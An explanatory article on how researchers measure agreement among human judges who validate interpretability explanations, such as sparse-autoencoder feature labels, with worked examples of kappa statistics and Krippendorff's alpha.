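# Measuring whether human judges agree when they validate AI explanations

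## What human judges do when they validate an explanation

Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems often describe what they find in a phrase or a few sentences and ask people whether the description is right. A person who rates, labels or checks such an explanation is a judge, and each thing the judge rates is an item. Judges sometimes give different answers to the same item. Agreement is the extent to which they give the same answer, and researchers often report it as evidence that others can rely on the judgments.

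In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They found a unit that becomes active when the model reads certain passages. One is about a bridge that every train line has to cross. Others mention the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, the Transbay Tube, and an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham. The researchers labeled the unit "transit infrastructure".

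Suppose two judges (invented here, unlike the passages and the label) have to say whether the label fits. One says yes, because bridges, tunnels and tubes all carry traffic. The other says no, because bus stations and airports are also transit infrastructure and none of the passages mentions them. This judge thinks "bridges and tunnels" would be a better label, since every passage involves a way over or under an obstacle. Neither judge misread anything, but the first checked only whether the label covers the passages, while the second also checked whether it is too broad.

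### How a feature gets its label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents what it has computed so far as a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers would like to interpret those numbers one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

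A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers, x, and computes a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b). The network learns W and b during training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry in f is a feature, and its size shows how strongly the feature is active. The network then approximates x from f. Training penalises both errors in this approximation and activity in f, so most features stay at zero most of the time. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

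Features have no names at first because nobody specifies in advance which concepts the network should learn to detect. A second language model can name them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked it for a concise description of the pattern. One feature was active on phrases about returning, retreating and circling back, and on the word "regression". Its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change. Finally, a scoring model used the label to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

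### Other kinds of explanation

The explanations in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe the text that activates a feature, what the model tends to write when researchers turn the feature up, and how the two are connected. In the paper's illustration, a feature activates on "cat" and promotes words like "cute". Two researchers separately judged 40 of these explanations. They agreed on 92.5% of the pass or fail decisions about whether the connection was plausible, but on only 70% of the decisions about its type. The second question had three answer options instead of two, which leaves more room to differ, but agreement was also lower by kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement.

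Highlighted inputs, an older kind of explanation, pick out the words or parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), judges saw only the words that a system had selected from a text, in no particular order, and had to predict the text's label. Two judges worked on film reviews and two on pairs of sentences. The researchers found some selections so ambiguous that they added a box for judges to tick when unsure.

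For models that process images, an explanation may be a set of pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small study of 100 features. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four generated images without text labels and rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning. They also described that meaning, so the researchers could measure how similar the descriptions were.

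A model can also write out reasons for its own answer. Feldhus and Kopf note that such reasons are more plausible than other explanations but are not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached the answer. One test is whether they help a judge predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used language models as judges for this test. Two judges made exactly the same prediction in 53% of cases when the explanation was the model's step-by-step reasoning, compared with 29% to 36% when it listed influential parts of the input in template sentences.

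### Clear, convincing or true

For any kind of explanation, a judge may have to say whether it is clear, convincing, or true of the model. Feldhus and Kopf find studies that ask about each of these. The answers can differ. For example, "words for colours" is a clear label even for a feature that responds to the names of months. A label can also be convincing because it fits the passages the judge sees, while the feature is active on many others that the judge never sees.

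To judge whether an explanation is true, people need some evidence of how the model actually behaves. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each worked through 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all. They had to pick the text that activated it. Each choice had a correct answer, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right. Someone guessing would get about 25 out of 50.

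A judge can confirm that a label is accurate and still miss a problem with the feature. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers checked labels for a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. One of them compared a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that was active only on "state". Each label was accurate on its own, but comparing them suggested that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary division. Anyone who relied on the first feature to find all "sta" words would miss one of the most common.

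The same study shows that one person's answer can change. Another expert read the suggested description "missing" for feature 10361, found few matching passages, and marked the explanation as needing revision. Later the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the explanation was good after all. Kim and colleagues attribute the first verdict to anchoring, because the expert had read the description before the passages.

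### Agreement, reliability and validity

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that shows how judges could agree and all be wrong. When the labelling model was given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television show. With the wider label, the scoring model was 93% accurate at predicting whether a passage activated the feature, compared with 74% with the narrow label.

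Five judges might see the narrow label next to the strongest passages. Every passage is about a buffer, so all five say the label fits. Agreement is 100%, but the judges share an error, because all five are wrong about the feature. Validity, the extent to which judgments are right about what they are supposed to measure, is therefore poor. A sixth judge who saw the same passages would probably make the same mistake, but a few passages about Buffy might correct all six.

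Reliability is the extent to which differences in scores reflect differences between the items rather than between the judges. If the five judges approve every label they see, they agree perfectly, but their scores cannot separate better labels from worse ones. Conversely, reliability can be high even when judges never give the same mark. Suppose two judges give five labels marks out of ten. One gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the other, who is stricter, gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. About 97% of the variance in these marks comes from differences between the labels.

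Kim and colleagues report that their experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained, as opposed to noisy (active on passages with no coherent pattern). Determining which expert was right is harder, because features have no answer key. One author spent about eight hours building a reference set of 233 features and could consult a language model's labels and reasons. Kim and colleagues describe the result as that author's interpretation, not independent ground truth.

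### History: from hand scoring to automated scoring

Before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the same Anthropic team began in 2023 with a much smaller, one-layer model. One researcher scored a sample of 162 features and neurons by hand, blind. Because there was only one judge, the team could not measure agreement between judges.

Studies in 2024 used more judges, but not always in a way that could show whether they agreed. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used five raters for 150 features from one model and seven for 192 features from another. The raters answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" when asked whether a feature was interpretable. The number of ratings matches the number of features, so each feature apparently had one judge. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors collectively inspected 30 features from each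 autoencoder. They warned that the method relied heavily on subjective judgment and that a rater might be overconfident or miss an abstract pattern.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had crowdworkers rate features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and features the researchers had picked as important to one task averaged 81.5. The authors said their selection of annotators had certainly influenced the results, and that a truly random sample of people would probably vary more.

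Automated scoring developed alongside this work. As Feldhus and Kopf recount, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A language model then predicted each neuron's activity from its label. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. In 2024, *Jumping Ahead* reported ratings from five people as well as automated ones, and Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score, from 0 to 3, how well passages matched a feature's description.

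Researchers had little alternative to automation because there were so many features. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study took between 40 and 55 seconds per label on average. At that pace, one person would need around two centuries of full-time work to get through 34 million features. EleutherAI, a research group that released open tools for the task, estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier automated methods.

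### Why human judgments still count

People now tend to check a sample of explanations, and researchers use their ratings to decide which automated scores to trust. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described 700 passages, on a four-point scale. One automated test, in which a model checks whether the right words in a passage are marked, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. A test that takes less compute, which compares the overall meaning of the label and the passage, had a correlation of 0.32. This is a good reason to prefer the first test if the human ratings are sound.

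Agreement between people also sets the level that an automated judge has to reach. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same examples. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers took this as support for using the model in place of human judges, though they noted that the study was limited in scale. Agreement would be just as high if the people and the model shared the same errors.

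When human judges disagree, their ratings are a questionable standard for testing explanations. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) tested automatic explanations of why a model misjudges depth in parts of an image. Five people rated 300 image regions and agreed modestly (0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic labels matched their consensus 25% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the most common answer. Disagreement among the raters probably does not explain all of this poor match, because the labels did no better against a set of ratings with higher agreement.

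Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, and many of these methods also end with a human verdict. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In other methods, an AI system criticises a piece of work and a person decides whether the criticism holds.

Feature labels could help overseers. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, although they cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features. An overseer who uses a "deception" feature as a warning sign depends on whoever checked its label. Kim and colleagues argue that if the checker was another language model, its mistakes may go undetected. Against their reference set, a method that used only automated scores wrongly accepted 58% of the noisy features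 as well explained. Their experts labelled some of the features, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. The resulting labels correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the automated method.

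## Choosing the question the judges answer

An agreement figure depends on the question as well as on the judges. The two judges who disagreed about "transit infrastructure" were asked a loose question, whether the label fits. If a researcher asked them something narrower, such as whether every passage mentions transit infrastructure, both would probably say yes. They might also both say yes if asked whether "bridges and tunnels" would be a better label.

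Researchers mostly use four kinds of task. Judges may have to:

- rate an explanation on a scale
- accept or reject it, or put it in a category
- use it to predict whether a feature is active on a new text
- look at several examples, often with no explanation at all, and pick the odd one out.

Ratings and verdicts are opinions, but predictions and odd-one-out choices have correct answers, because researchers can run the model and record whether the feature was active.

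### Rating on a scale

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, judges wrote a description of each feature, then scored its interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100. They saw the tokens on which the feature was most active, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages shaded to show its activity. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 for interpretability, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons.

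The researchers reported these averages but not how much the judges agreed. An average of 52.8 could mean that most judges gave most features middling scores, or that one judge gave 90 where another would have given 15. The researchers did notice that judges tended to describe what the passages were about, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. If most judges make this error, they may agree about a grammatical feature and still be wrong.

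Judges can agree closely even on a long scale. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), researchers adjusted the internal activity of language models to push them towards or away from certain behaviours. Two volunteers then scored 180 of the models' responses from 0 to 10. Each behaviour had its own scoring guide, and the volunteers had to record the part of the response that supported their score. Their scores differed by at most one point for 82.2% of responses. Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones, was 0.920.

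The guide probably helped the judges agree, but so did the choice of responses. A third came from models pushed one way, a third from models pushed the other way, and a third from models left alone. Many of the responses may therefore have been clear cases. Explanations of features do not come in such extremes, so judges might agree less about them even with an equally good guide.

### Verdicts and categories

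In the study by Liu and colleagues, the same two judges agreed more often on whether a feature's input and output were plausibly connected than on the type of connection. Both were researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders, and neither saw the other's answers or the automated scores. They rated plausibility on a five-point scale and chose one of three labels for the type:

- Equivalent, if both ends express the same concept
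- Shift, if the concepts differ but have a recognisable link, as with "cat" and "cute"
- Break, if there is no coherent link.

The plausibility ratings differed by at most one point for 92.5% of features, with a weighted kappa of 0.841. The researchers counted any rating of 4 or 5 as a pass. Across the 40 features, kappa was 0.826 for these pass verdicts but only 0.576 for the relation labels.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Based on the published figures, the judges would have agreed by chance on about 57% of the pass verdicts and 29% of the relation labels. Even after correcting for this, they agreed less on the relation labels.

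One reason may be that a pass verdict hides small differences. A judge who gives 4 and a judge who gives 5 both pass the explanation, but any difference in relation labels counts as a full disagreement. For a feature that activates on "doctor" and promotes "hospital", one judge might see a single medical concept and choose Equivalent, while the other sees two linked concepts and chooses Shift. Both could still give the connection 5 for plausibility.

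The pass verdict is enough for deciding whether to keep an explanation, but some findings need the finer question. For example, Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions at both ends had different meanings at each end. An automated judge assigned the labels behind that figure, and people agreed less on those labels.

### Predicting when a feature is active

Judges can also use an explanation to make predictions. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about whether features would be active. In *SAEExplainer*, judges picked which of two similar texts activated a feature. With the best method's labels, they were right about an average of 43.67 features out of 50.

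A task like this has only two answers, so two judges agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 87% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 78% of items. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on more items without being any more accurate. We can't tell from an average of 43.67 whether the three judges missed the same features.

A wrong prediction can also come from a poor label, two very similar texts, or a judge who has stopped paying attention. Ratings have similar problems, but with predictions researchers know which answers are wrong and can go back to look at them.

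### Picking the odd one out

The odd-one-out task comes from research on topic models. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics, which, like features, have no names at first. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the common assumption that these topics mean something to people. They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight crowdworkers which one did not belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" from a list that otherwise contains dogs, cats and farm animals. If the words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and about one in six will be right.

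A topic's score is the share of judges who pick the planted intruder, so a topic can score low even when the judges agree. One topic contained political words such as "committee" and "legislation", but also "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so the topic could score no more than 12.5% despite their near-complete agreement. The judges had found a real fault in the topic, but if the researchers had looked only at agreement, they would have counted it among the clearest.

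Ratings and odd-one-out choices can also lead to different conclusions about the same material. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) used both tasks, with at least 15 crowdworkers per topic for each. One model did better on the odd-one-out task, called word intrusion, and another on a three-point rating scale. A topic with the words "condolences", "mourns" and "heartfelt" had an average rating of 2.6 out of 3, but only 23% of judges found its intruder. The topic came from newspaper obituaries, and its list also included "board of directors". Judges reasonably rated the words as related, but anyone looking for the intruder had more than one candidate.

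Agreement on the ratings was fairly high. Hoyle and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the average of the other judges' scores and found a mean correlation of 0.75. They could not have told from that correlation that a different model did better on the other task.

The number of possible answers matters too. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested topics from philosophy of science journals on philosophy students. Five students did word intrusion with five words at a time. Another five saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. Average agreement was similar, at 80.3% on the first task and 77.1% on the second, but kappa was 0.688 for word intrusion and only 0.270 for the question about one topic or two. People who choose between two answers often agree by chance. The researchers also made that question difficult on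 purpose by mixing the most similar topics.

Difficulty also varied within word intrusion. Judges did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the other words (correlation −0.145). Prouteau and colleagues recommend controlling for this in advance. Otherwise, one model may appear to have clearer topics because its intruders happened to be easier to find.

#### Choosing between two images

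Researchers who study image models use a related task with two options. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine models. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and had to choose which of two new images activated it more strongly. With no written label, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They also rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

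Thirty people judged each unit. When the examples were real images, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still uses this design, with an automated judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, making the same kind of choice for 5,000 pairs of images at a time. The explanation can be a set of images or a written description, so researchers can compare the two.

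#### Finding the intruder among passages

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the odd-one-out task to features from four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their test used no written explanation of the feature. Most tests begin with one, and a poor explanation can make a good feature look uninterpretable.

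The judge sees five snippets of text, each 32 tokens long. Four activate the feature and one, the intruder, does not. The researchers divide the feature's activations into ten bands by strength and take all four activating snippets from the same band. They highlight the active tokens in these snippets, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder so that the highlighting does not reveal it. The intruder comes from a pool of snippets that activate other features. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

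People found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is not much better than guessing.

For a smaller set of 40 features, Paulo and Belrose compared two human judges. They calculated each judge's accuracy on each feature, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87. The scores of an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had correlations of 0.86 with one person's scores and 0.69 with the other's. Paulo and Belrose call this agreement promising.

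The evidence is limited, though. The judges wrote the paper and know more about features than most people. Each feature had only three to five sets of snippets, and with three sets, one lucky guess raises a judge's score by 33 percentage points. The sample of 40 features is also small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.77 to 0.93 for the two people, and about 0.48 to 0.82 for the lower of Claude's two figures.

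These correlations also compare scores for whole features, not individual answers. Suppose two judges each get three out of four sets right for a feature but miss different sets. Their scores are identical even though they picked the same snippet in only two sets. The 0.87 is better described as evidence of reliability, because it shows that both people found the same features easy or hard.

Paulo and Belrose used the larger set of 56 features to compare human accuracy with other ways of scoring a feature. People judged 10 to 20 sets of snippets per feature, and the automated methods used 100.

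| Method compared with human accuracy on the intruder task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, same task | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, same task | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B, same task | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, same task | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same task | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing: a model uses a label to check whether the right tokens are highlighted | 0.69 |
| Detection: a model uses a label to predict which passages activate the feature | 0.50 |
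| Example embedding: a small model measures whether activating passages resemble each other | 0.48 |

A separate comparison by rank gave 0.85 for Claude. People mostly scored higher than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests the automated judge was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see.

The four larger language models correlated more strongly with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share errors that people do not make. The human scores may also have been noisier, since people saw far fewer snippets.

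The tests that use labels unsurprisingly had lower correlations with human accuracy than the larger language models did on the intruder task, because they measure something else. A high score on the intruder task shows that people can see a pattern in the snippets, but not that a particular label describes it correctly. To check the label, researchers still have to show it to judges.

### What the strongest activations leave out

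When judges check a label, they often see it next to the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They can tell whether the label fits those passages, but not whether the feature activates on everything the label describes, because they never see the passages where it stayed inactive. The label "harmful requests" might fit every passage they see even if the feature misses half of all harmful requests, which someone using the feature to detect such requests would need to know.

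Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this problem is. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it and had the model write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had scored as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

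This is about 6% of the features, so most did reasonably well. But the researchers left out rare features and those that needed a longer passage to become active, and the share may be different for these. Sensitivity was also lower in larger sparse autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million.

The new texts might have been bad imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that had activated it. The judges found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature. People could hardly tell from reading a text whether the feature had been active. Judges who saw only the strongest activations could therefore make the same error about such a feature, as with the label about buffers.

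Judges also don't see images that activate a unit more weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment for two models with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even when the new images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and it fell almost to the level of guessing when the examples were synthetic images. Units that people understood well in the original experiment were not necessarily easy to understand with less extreme images.

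Paulo and Belrose found a milder decline with text. They also tried a version of their task in which all five snippets activated the feature, but one came from a different strength band. When that snippet came from the weakest band and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The strongest activations therefore often look different from the weakest.

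Liu and colleagues score a label automatically. A language model writes some texts that fit the label and some near misses that do not. Coverage (C) is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection (R) is the share of near misses that do not activate it. The score is 2CR/(C + R), which is low if either share is low.

For example, suppose a feature responds only to cats but is labeled "animals". Texts about plants do not activate it, so R is 1. If only one in five of the animal texts mentions a cat, C is 0.2, and the score is 0.33. A simple average would be 0.6. The label "Siamese cats" would have the opposite problem, because texts about other cats would activate the feature even though the label does not cover them. To pass, a label needs at least 0.8 on both measures.

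Researchers could give human judges the same mixture of texts and ask them to predict which ones activate the feature. Agreement might well be lower than when they all look at the strongest activations, since near misses are harder to judge, but it would be better evidence about the label.

### Blinding, order and control items

Whatever the question, judges should not have information that could bias their answers. *SAEExplainer* hid which method had produced each label, so judges could not favour the new method. Liu and colleagues kept the two judges' answers separate. A judge who has seen a colleague's answer may repeat it, which would inflate any agreement figure.

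Blinding is also useful when someone has to settle a disagreement. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the two volunteers differed by three points or more on 17 responses. One of the study's authors set the final scores for these without knowing which model had written each response, how the researchers had steered that model, or the automated judges' verdicts.

The order of items can also affect judges. Someone who sees the same feature several times in a row may learn its pattern. To reduce this, Paulo and Belrose switched between features at random and did not tell the judges how strong the activations were. Prouteau and colleagues shuffled the items and the words within each item. If all judges see the items in the same order, they may get tired at the same point and make mistakes on the same items, which could raise agreement.

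The order in which judges see the parts of an item also matters. In Kim and colleagues' study, the expert who rejected the description "missing" had read it before the passages. Showing the passages first would let judges form their own view before seeing the description.

Judges who learn from the same feedback may become more alike, so their agreement may not carry over to people without that training. Zimmermann and colleagues gave feedback after every choice. Chang and colleagues also did so, showing people the planted intruder as if it were another user's choice, to make the task more engaging. Small experiments suggested that this did not bias the answers.

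Control items are items whose correct answer the researchers already know. The simplest control for a label is to show it with passages from a different feature. A judge who approves every label will approve this one too, and the researchers will know that the judge's other approvals mean little. Tian and colleagues applied the same idea to texts by including 16 that were written for other features, and the judges rated all of them as unrelated or weakly related. The judges also rated 96% of the 24 genuine examples as closely related or indistinguishable. These results make it easier to believe their ratings of the texts that had failed to activate a feature.

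Researchers often use controls to remove careless judges. Hoyle and colleagues added 16 deliberately poor topics to their rating task, partly for this purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues included five fairly obvious choices among 40 real ones, and excluded people who failed these, struggled with the practice items, or answered unusually fast or slowly. Only about 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses passed all the checks, so the published accuracy describes careful crowdworkers, not all participants.

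Obvious controls will not catch a judge who pays attention but accepts labels that are slightly wrong. Researchers need harder controls for that, such as the label "railways" paired with passages about all kinds of bridges and tunnels. They should also leave easy controls out of the agreement figure. If two judges agree on 28 of 40 real items and on all 10 controls, including the controls raises the figure from 70% to 76%.

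## Calculating agreement

Suppose two judges read the same 100 explanations and accept or reject each one. Both accept 70 and both reject 10. Each judge also accepts 10 that the other rejects.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judges give the same answer. Here it is (70 + 10)/100, or 0.80.

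Some of this agreement would occur even if the judges ignored the explanations. Each judge accepts 80% of the explanations. Two judges who accepted 80% at random would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a medical example with the same figures, in which two observers whose ratings are unrelated agree on 68% of subjects. That may not sound much worse than 80% agreement.

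### Cohen's kappa

The statistician Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 to allow for this. As McHugh explains in an article on the statistic, Cohen pointed out that people who do not know the right answer will still agree some of the time. The formula is:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. For two judges:

E = Σ p(k) × q(k)

Here p(k) is the share of items that one judge puts in category k, q(k) is the other judge's share, and Σ means the sum over all categories.

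In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. The judges' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. E is the agreement they would reach if they kept their usual acceptance rates but answered independently, so kappa does not measure how often they guessed.

Now suppose each judge accepts only half of the explanations. Both accept 40, both reject 40, and each again accepts 10 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but E is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

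The judges disagree on 20 explanations in both cases. If each judge accepted 80% of the explanations at random, they would disagree on 32, so 20 is not much of an improvement. If each accepted half at random, they would disagree on 50, so 20 is a much larger improvement.

In real data too, two items can have the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. In *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)*, two raters applied a checklist to 27 research reviews. They agreed on 89% of the reviews for both the item on participants' gender and the item on leadership, but kappa was 0.85 for gender and 0.46 for leadership. Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when one category is rare, and prefer alternatives such as Gwet's AC1.

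### Ordered scales

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own weight:

κw = 1 − [Σ w(j, k) × o(j, k)] / [Σ w(j, k) × p(j) × q(k)]

- w(j, k) is the weight for a disagreement between categories j and k. It is 0 when j and k are the same.
- o(j, k) is the share of items that one judge puts in category j and the other puts in category k.
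- p(j) and q(k) are the two judges' shares, as before, and both sums run over all pairs of categories.

Researchers commonly weight each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings on the scale (linear weights) or by the square of that distance (quadratic weights). Quadratic weights make large disagreements count for much more than small ones.

Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* whose categories do not form a numerical scale. Two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks. They agree on 88, and kappa is 0.801. Six of the 12 disagreements are between a request and a check, which are fairly similar. When each of these six counts as half a disagreement, weighted kappa is 0.816.

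### Three or more judges

When three judges rate an item, two may accept it and one may reject it. There are three pairs of judges, and only one pair agrees, so agreement on this item is 1/3. Fleiss' kappa averages this figure over all items. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, (O − E)/(1 − E), but with different definitions of O and E:

O = average over items of Σ n(i, k) × [n(i, k) − 1] / [m(m − 1)]

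E = Σ r(k)²

- m is the number of judges who rate each item.
- n(i, k) is the number of judges who put item i in category k.
- r(k) is the share of all judgments, from all judges together, that fall in category k.

Each item needs the same number of ratings, but they can come from different people.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own acceptance rate, while Fleiss' kappa uses the average rate across judges, so Fleiss' kappa is not quite an extension of Cohen's, despite its name. The two values differ when one judge is more lenient. Suppose both judges accept 60 explanations, both reject 20, and Judge A accepts another 20 that Judge B rejects. Raw agreement is again 0.80, but Cohen's kappa is 0.545 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.524.

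Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when researchers want to know whether other judges would reproduce the result, because differences in leniency make that harder. They think Cohen's kappa is more informative about the answers these particular judges agree on. If an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst both recommend buying a share, that is better evidence than the same advice from two optimists. They find that the choice rarely makes much difference in practice, especially with many judges. Researchers should still say which kappa they used, since many papers call both "kappa".

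### Missing ratings

Judges do not always rate every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, and it works with any number of judges and with categories, ranks or scores. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose it as the standard measure for this reason. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − D / C

D is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. C is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. In full:

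D = (1/V) × Σ S(i) / [m(i) − 1]

C = Σ v(x) × v(y) × d(x, y) / [V(V − 1)]

- d(x, y) is the size of the disagreement between ratings x and y. For categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For scores, it is (x − y)².
- m(i) is the number of judges who rated item i.
- S(i) is the sum of d over all pairs of ratings for item i, counting each pair in both orders.
- V is the total number of ratings, leaving out any item that only one judge rated.
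- v(x) is how many of these ratings are equal to x.

The sum in D runs over items, and the sum in C runs over all combinations of x and y.

In the first example, the two judges give 200 verdicts, with 160 acceptances and 40 rejections. The judges disagree on 20 items, and each pair counts twice, so D = 40/200 = 0.20. C is 2 × 160 × 40/(200 × 199), or about 0.322. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.322, or about 0.378.

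Alpha is slightly higher than the kappa of 0.375 because it corrects for small samples. Its calculation draws two verdicts at random without replacement, which makes C slightly larger than the 0.32 in the kappa calculation. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of ratings grows.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. One item has only one rating, so it is excluded, leaving 40 ratings. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as scores with equal steps between them. Most of the disagreements are between neighbouring numbers, and these disagreements count less when the numbers have an order.

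Researchers should therefore decide what kind of scale they have before they calculate alpha. Otherwise they could try all three versions and report the highest value.

### Agreement and correlation

Suppose two judges rate four explanations on a five-point scale. Judge A is more generous and always gives one point more.

| Explanation | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
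| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

They never give the same score, but they put the explanations in exactly the same order. Different statistics give very different results for these eight scores:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
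| Krippendorff's alpha for scores | 0.71 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC for consistency | 1 |
| Correlation | 1 |

Correlation measures how closely one judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the other's, so it ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores. If Judge B gave 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 instead, the correlation would still be 1, although the judges' scores would be further apart.

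Whether this matters depends on how researchers use the scores. If they only want to find the best explanation, they could use either judge's scores. But if they accept every explanation that scores at least 4, they would accept two using Judge A's scores and one using Judge B's.

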